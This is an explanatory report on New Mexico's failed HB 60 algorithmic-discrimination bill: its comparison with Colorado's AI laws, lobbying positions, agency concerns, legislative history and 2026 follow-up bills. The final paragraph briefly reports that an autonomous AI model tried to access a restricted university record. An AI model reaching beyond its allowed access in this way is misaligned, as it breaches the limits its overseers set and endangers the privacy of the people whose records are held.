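Both texts also preserved everyone's ability to comply with municipal law. Mendez warned that this might let a city change or limit how the act applied within its borders, but the committee kept the provision.

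### HB 60 and Colorado's 2024 law

Many of these provisions came from Colorado. The table below compares both versions of HB 60 with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) as enacted.

| | Colorado SB 24-205 | HB 60, introduced | HB 60, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Same | Same |
| Impact assessments | Yearly and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Same | Same |
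| Review for discrimination | Yearly | Once, by March 1, 2027 | Once, 120 days after the rules |
| Small-deployer exemption | Fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, plus other conditions | Fewer than 50 full-time employees, plus other conditions | Fewer than 50 consumers affected, plus other conditions |
| Duties lifted by that exemption | Risk management program, assessments and website notice | Assessments and related duties only | Assessments and related duties only |
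| Public bodies | Not named; a deployer is a "person doing business in this state" | Not named; a deployer is a "person" | Expressly included |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes, for those that meet their duties | Mentioned but never created | None |
| Affirmative defense | Permanent; several recognized frameworks qualify | Permanent; only frameworks designated by the department qualify | Five conditions; ends after one year |
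| Who may sue under the act | Attorney General only | Department and consumers | Department and consumers |

The largest difference was over who could sue. Colorado's law also made a violation an unfair trade practice, but it gave the Attorney General exclusive enforcement authority and expressly ruled out private suits. House Bill 60 had a similar unfair practice clause without that restriction, which is why the question of damages arose.

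The two measures also treated government differently. Colorado's law covered decisions about "an essential government service" but did not name public agencies as deployers. The substitute named public entities but left government services off its list of covered decisions. Some agency decisions would still have been covered. For example, Hilla expected the substitute to apply to New Mexico's Medicaid system. The New Mexico Department of Information Technology thought even the introduced bill might make it a developer or deployer.

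Colorado's defense was easier to use than either of New Mexico's. There, a company could rely on the AI risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology together with an international standard, or on another recognized framework at least as strict as the law. In New Mexico, nobody could have used the defense until the department designated a framework.

Hilla described HB 60 as "closely aligned" with the Colorado law. The introduced bill listed the same 18 excluded technologies in the same order, from anti-fraud tools to chatbots. It also shared Colorado's puzzling condition that an exempt deployer's system must continue learning from outside data, and the gap that let a deployer report discrimination to the state without telling the developer.

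The clearest sign that the bill drew on Colorado's law is its mention of a "rebuttable presumption". Colorado's law creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and later limits any "rebuttable presumption or affirmative defense" to suits by the Attorney General. The introduced bill reproduced that limit almost word for word but left out the provision creating the presumption. The committee then changed the phrase to "affirmative defense presumption", which has no clear meaning.

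The introduced bill also copied a health care exemption from Colorado's law imprecisely. Colorado's law referred to organizations covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the federal law best known for its medical privacy rules. The bill referred to "federal health insurance law", which sounds like a different body of law. The committee deleted the exemption.

HB 60 also differed from Colorado's law. Colorado required only "high-level summaries of the type of data" used in training, whereas HB 60 specified in detail what such a summary had to contain. The introduced bill also mistakenly refers to the "Artificial Intelligence Use Act", a name that does not come from Colorado's law and may be left over from an earlier title.

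### How Colorado replaced its law

When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's law in May 2024, he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. EPIC reports that attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. In a special session that August, legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). HB 60 would have taken effect a day later, on July 1, 2026.

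xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged Colorado's law in court. On April 27, 2026, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking its enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Such an order does not decide whether a law is valid. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's Attorney General, Phillip Weiser, also said he would not enforce the law that summer.

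On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This seems to set a higher threshold than the substitute's "partial basis", under which even a minor score could count. The new law also omits the duty of care and the impact assessments, the two central duties that HB 60 had taken from Colorado.

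Businesses had criticized the old law's risk management and assessment requirements, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to wider concerns about overregulation, which led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee. The committee's report recommended the changes that became SB 26-189. Goodwin sees the same concerns in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act, though that agreement came in May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee's work.

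Colorado's new law goes further than either version of HB 60 in at least one respect, because it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A tenant-screening company, for example, could not use its contract to make a landlord pay for the company's own discrimination.

SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. xAI's lawsuit was still pending in May 2026 and could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

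## Who supported and opposed the bill, and how it died

Businesses objected to HB 60 much as they did to Colorado's law. On January 30, 2025, three trade groups wrote to the House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee about the introduced bill. The Electronic Transactions Association opposed it, and the US Chamber of Commerce urged the committee not to pass it as drafted. The SIIA listed "concerns and reservations" but did not ask the committee to reject it.

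Most of the supporting letters went to the House Judiciary Committee in late February, just before it approved the substitute. Consumer Reports and EPIC wrote in favor. The Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2025) sent Ben Winters, its director of AI and privacy, who cited studies of racial and gender discrimination and called for regulation. The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an AI policy group, had supported the bill from the start. Its adviser Steve Wimmer testified to the first committee with Chandler and Cris Moore, the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist, according to TCAI's *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025).

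### Private lawsuits

The Chamber objected most strongly to letting consumers sue. Richards (2025), who wrote its letter, argued that private rights of action had a long record of abuse, particularly against small businesses. The letter gives no examples. Consumers could not have won damages under the bill, but they could have recovered attorney fees, so a law firm could have searched for companies without the required website notice and sued each of them.

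The Electronic Transactions Association argued that the state was better placed to enforce the act, because one person would struggle to work out how an AI system had used their data. This is a good argument about proving bias, since a rejected rental applicant cannot tell from her own score whether the system disfavors a group. But she could prove a missing notice or a refused appeal with her own correspondence, so the argument is weak for those claims.

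Supporters saw residents' ability to sue as one of the bill's strengths. EPIC (2025) emphasized that residents could hold companies accountable in court. The Transparency Coalition considered HB 60 an improvement on Colorado's law. The group said individuals could "sue for harm", which makes the remedy sound more certain than it was.

The committee kept the right to sue and did little about the Chamber's complaint that small businesses acting in good faith had too little protection. The substitute made the affirmative defense harder to use and no longer exempted deployers from impact assessments on the basis of staff size.

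### How much the bill covered

In the SIIA's letter, Wilson (2025) recommended a narrower definition of "substantial factor" from a Virginia bill, which required an AI output to be the "principal basis" for a decision and capable of altering it. If an employer gave an AI ranking a third of the weight in hiring and an interview the rest, Virginia's definition would probably have excluded the ranking, but both versions of HB 60 would have covered it. The committee narrowed the definition less than the SIIA wanted. It dropped outputs that merely could influence a decision but kept those that were a "partial basis" for one.

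Consumer groups liked the bill's breadth. Consumer Reports praised it for having few of the "get out of jail free" provisions that it said technology lobbyists regularly try to insert. In its letter to the committee, *H.B. 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act* (Williams, 2025), EPIC also welcomed the absence of many loopholes found in other states' bills. Neither letter makes clear whether the group had seen the substitute, which removed some exclusions but strengthened others.

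The payments industry objected more specifically that the term "a financial service" was too broad. It feared that the term would cover software that sorts expenses for a budget, reads data from tax forms or suggests a credit card. The bill would not have covered most of these uses, such as sorting expenses, because a consequential decision had to have a material effect on whether somebody got a service or on its cost or terms.

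The Electronic Transactions Association proposed that the bill cover only "a consumer lending decision" instead of financial services. That would have left out a bank's use of AI to refuse someone a checking account, which can do as much harm as refusing a small loan. The committee kept financial services in the bill.

The association asked the committee to delete the proviso that could make anti-fraud technology high-risk again, and the committee did. Because the act required notices only for high-risk systems, the deletion also met the association's request that companies not have to warn consumers when they use AI to detect fraud. But it would have left customers with no right under the act to an explanation if a fraud filter wrongly blocked their loans.

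### Whether existing law was enough

Richards argued that existing laws already covered many uses of AI and that nobody had analyzed where New Mexico's laws left gaps. Asking for such an analysis was reasonable, especially since the bill would have overlapped with civil rights, credit and consumer protection law. Supporters agreed that those laws applied but thought they were hard to enforce, and a list of gaps in the statutes would not have shown whether supporters were right about enforcement.

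Consumer Reports gave examples of AI systems that had gone wrong, including an algorithm hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Researchers found it biased against Black patients because it predicted who would cost the most rather than who would become sickest. HB 60 could have covered a similar tool in New Mexico.

Two of the other examples support the bill less well. One job assessment gave high marks for English proficiency to someone who had answered only in German, and a widely used sepsis predictor was only slightly better than chance. The bill's disclosure rules might have exposed such failures, but its duty of care covered only algorithmic discrimination, which requires more than inaccuracy.

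The Electronic Transactions Association said its members already complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, which applies whether or not a lender uses AI. It also said consumers could already correct their data under privacy laws. It is doubtful that this was generally true in New Mexico, where legislators were still debating a consumer privacy bill, HB 410, that session. Federal law does let people dispute errors in their credit reports, but a tenant score or a hiring model may use data that isn't in those reports.

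The association also asked for Colorado's exemption for banks. The wording it quoted would have exempted any bank that a regulator examined under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI. The committee kept HB 60's narrower exemption, which applied only if the rules included audits for discrimination.

Richards also warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would be costly for small businesses. By the Chamber's count, 98% of them used tools that were "in some way AI-enabled", but most such tools do not make consequential decisions, so the figure is of little use in estimating the cost of HB 60. The patchwork was a more serious problem for companies operating in several states, although HB 60 would have let them reuse an impact assessment prepared under a similar law.

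### Reasonable care or a ban

Neither side was satisfied with the bill's duty of care. The bill's main duties applied to systems that a developer offered or a deployer used, and by then the company could test the finished product. The payments industry overstated the requirement when it complained that companies would have to predict a model's risks before building or training it.

EPIC and Consumer Reports would have preferred an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Reports thought a ban would also prevent confusion about the legal standard when the state brought a case, because it would match existing civil rights law. Both groups still urged the committee to approve the bill, and Williams called it "a significant step forward". The committee kept the bill's duty of care instead of replacing it with a ban.

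### What state agencies expected

The objections from inside the state government were partly about money. Hilla reported that costs would begin in fiscal year 2027, which started on July 1, 2026, the day the act would have taken effect. Other agencies besides the state department of justice would have needed money. The courts had estimated that the introduced bill would cost them $400,000 in extra staffing. Hilla expected the substitute to cost more because it expressly covered public bodies, but gave no total.

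The Department of Information Technology wanted the bill to exempt state agencies. In its analysis of the introduced bill, the department warned that, without new funding, the act could keep agencies from adopting AI to help people with licenses or benefits. It proposed overseeing agencies' AI itself, together with the state's Office of Cybersecurity. An agency would have had to submit a plan covering operational, financial and technical risks, and get it approved before developing or deploying any AI system. The two offices would also have written rules on bias and annual reviews, and each would have needed one more employee.

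This proposal was stricter than HB 60 in one way, because it required approval before a system went into use. But it would have had one part of the government check another, and it gave residents no right to an explanation, an appeal or a lawsuit. Another department's approval of the plan would have been little help to someone whom an AI system wrongly denied Medicaid. The committee rejected the department's request and named public entities in the substitute.

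Hilla also worried that smaller public bodies, such as local housing authorities and school districts, might not have the staff to assess an AI system. Several districts were already using AI to track student absences. It was also unclear whether an office that only oversaw another agency's system would have to report discrimination it found there.

Agencies did win some narrower changes. The committee deleted "educational opportunity" from the list of consequential decisions and "proprietary information" from the confidentiality rules. It also added an exclusion for some chatbots, which partly addressed the information technology department's fear that the bill would cover nearly all of the state's generative AI.

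The Economic Development Department feared that compliance costs would discourage AI startups from moving to New Mexico. But the substitute covered developers that did business in the state, wherever they were based, so a Texas startup selling tenant scores to Santa Fe landlords would have had the same duties as one in Albuquerque. The more likely risk was that some companies would stop selling in New Mexico, a small market.

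Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center in Albuquerque, noted that measures of bias were inconsistent and sometimes conflicted. The committee did not solve this technical problem.

A test that compares error rates between groups can conflict with one that compares rejection rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for apartments, and 10 from the first group and 20 from the second would later fail to pay rent. A landlord using a perfect score would reject exactly those 30 people. The score would pass the first test because it makes no errors, but fail the second because 10% of one group and 20% of the other would be rejected. To equalize the rejection rates, the landlord would have to turn away reliable tenants from the first group or accept unreliable ones from the second.

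HB 60 required developers to disclose which measures they had used but let them choose the measures, so two companies could each have picked the one that made their product look fair. Sandia thought the bill should focus on transparency and make the user of an AI system liable for unlawful decisions.

Hilla's report on the substitute, dated two days after the committee's vote, still listed an exclusion for "narrow procedural tasks" that the committee had removed. Legislators who relied on the report to prepare for a floor debate would have misunderstood what the bill covered.

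### From committee to the last day

The House received the bill on January 21, 2025, and sent it to two committees the next day. The Consumer and Public Affairs Committee approved it 4-1, with Block opposed and Lord absent, according to the committee's report (New Mexico House Consumer & Public Affairs Committee, 2025). The Transparency Coalition gives the vote as 5-1.

On February 24, the New Mexico House Judiciary Committee (2025) approved the substitute 8 to 3. Chandler, the bill's sponsor and the committee's chair, voted for it. Andrea Romero, a co-sponsor, sat on both committees and voted for the bill in each.

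The committee recommended that the substitute pass in place of the introduced bill, which is how New Mexico's committees normally replace a text. Its "Do Not Pass" recommendation applied only to the introduced bill. Some accounts mistakenly say the bill died at this point, and *New Mexico AI Laws and Regulation* (Recording Law, 2026) gives the date as February 25. The mistake is easy to make because the action history in *New Mexico House Bill HB60* (LegiPlex, 2025) ends on that date with an entry that includes the words "Do Not Pass".

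The substitute was still pending on March 22, the last day of the session. The New Mexico House of Representatives' *Daily Calendar* (2025) for that day lists it eighth among 44 measures awaiting a final House vote. Another AI bill, which aimed to stop landlords from using AI to manipulate rents, was fifth. HB 60 never passed the House, so the occasional claim that it died in the Senate is wrong.

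By that morning the bill had almost no chance anyway, because even if the House had passed it at once, the Senate would have had only hours to consider a long, technical bill it had never seen. The House had effectively let it die over the previous three and a half weeks, when the Senate still had time to act.

### Who stopped it

Chandler blamed the technology industry. "The forces were out and about to try to squash that," she told Source New Mexico in December 2025, adding that she meant "Big Tech".

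Trade groups lobbied against the introduced bill, and the SIIA alone represented about 375 companies. According to City Desk's *Big tech lobbies New Mexico for AG backed bill* (2025), the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose partners include Amazon, Google and Meta, also lobbied during the session, speaking to a House committee on February 26. It was there to support HB 410, the privacy bill, not to oppose HB 60.

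None of this shows that lobbying kept HB 60 from a vote. The calendar doesn't list reasons, and many other bills were on it. Two of Chandler's other bills were further down, as was a bill on museum and park admission for adopted children that nobody had voted against in committee. A crowded session alone could explain the result.

House leaders can bring forward a bill they care about, however, and Democrats had the votes to pass this one if they agreed on it. One of the committee members who approved the substitute was J. Martínez, apparently the Speaker, Javier Martínez. Chandler's account does not explain why he and the other leaders did not find time for the bill. Private lobbying is a plausible explanation, but so are doubts about the cost or the text itself.

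### The narrower bill of 2026

Legislators disagreed about what to try next. At a committee meeting in July 2025, Senator William Soules questioned whether states should regulate AI at all, according to *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI* (DeDios, 2025). If New Mexico did act, he wanted to fund an agency that could adapt its rules, because a "super long technical bill" would soon be obsolete. HB 60 had allowed some of this flexibility by leaving the standards for risk management to the state department of justice, but it had also fixed many details in law. Chandler replied that the state had to act because the federal government had not. Most committee members pledged to work on a plan for the longer session of 2027.

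At an event in December 2025, Chandler said she would bring back a "pared-down" HB 60 focused on transparency, including a requirement that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine. Other states were also turning to narrower laws. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said at the same event that 10 states had adopted rules on AI in health care in 2025, while few had passed comprehensive laws.

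The result was HB 28, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, filed on January 5, 2026. Chandler planned for it to keep HB 60's aim of telling people when they were dealing with AI. A bill limited to transparency would have dropped the duty of care and the risk management programs, which required companies to prevent discrimination and not just disclose their use of AI. That narrower approach was close to what Sandia had recommended a year earlier.

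HB 28 did not get as far as HB 60. On January 21, 16 days after it was filed, the House marked it "not printed" and postponed it indefinitely, without a recorded vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026).

HB 28 probably failed because of the legislative calendar, not its content. In even-numbered years, New Mexico's regular session lasts no more than 30 days. Legislators may then consider only budget and revenue bills, bills the governor requests in a special message, and bills the governor vetoed after the previous session (Niparko, *AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). HB 28 was not a budget bill, and HB 60 had never reached the governor, so Chandler needed a message from Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham. HB 22, a bill on deepfake images, also failed.

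Other legislators sponsored bills on parts of HB 60's subject in the same session. Romero co-sponsored HB 174, the Chatbot Safety Act. Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico bill could regulate AI chatbots to protect children, teens* describes it as a response to the risks chatbots pose to young people's mental health. The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 68* dealt with AI in public bodies, as HB 184 had in 2024, and listed several of the same areas as HB 60, including housing, insurance and legal services.

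### Plans for 2027

The next session opens on January 19, 2027, and lasts 60 days, so legislators can hear an AI bill without the governor's permission. Linda Trujillo, who co-sponsored HB 60, is now the Senate majority leader (Johnson, 2026, *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*). Deb Haaland, also a Democrat, becomes governor in January.

Attention has shifted to other problems. *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (Gentin and Bates, 2026) reports that legislators are working out how long a moratorium on data centers should last and what rules should follow it. In October 2026, the Attorney General and a legislator from Santa Fe proposed AI safety measures after an autonomous AI model tried to access a restricted record at the University of New Mexico, according to *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures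 after UNM breach* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026). Both efforts began with concerns different from the biased hiring tools and tenant scores that HB 60 was meant to address.
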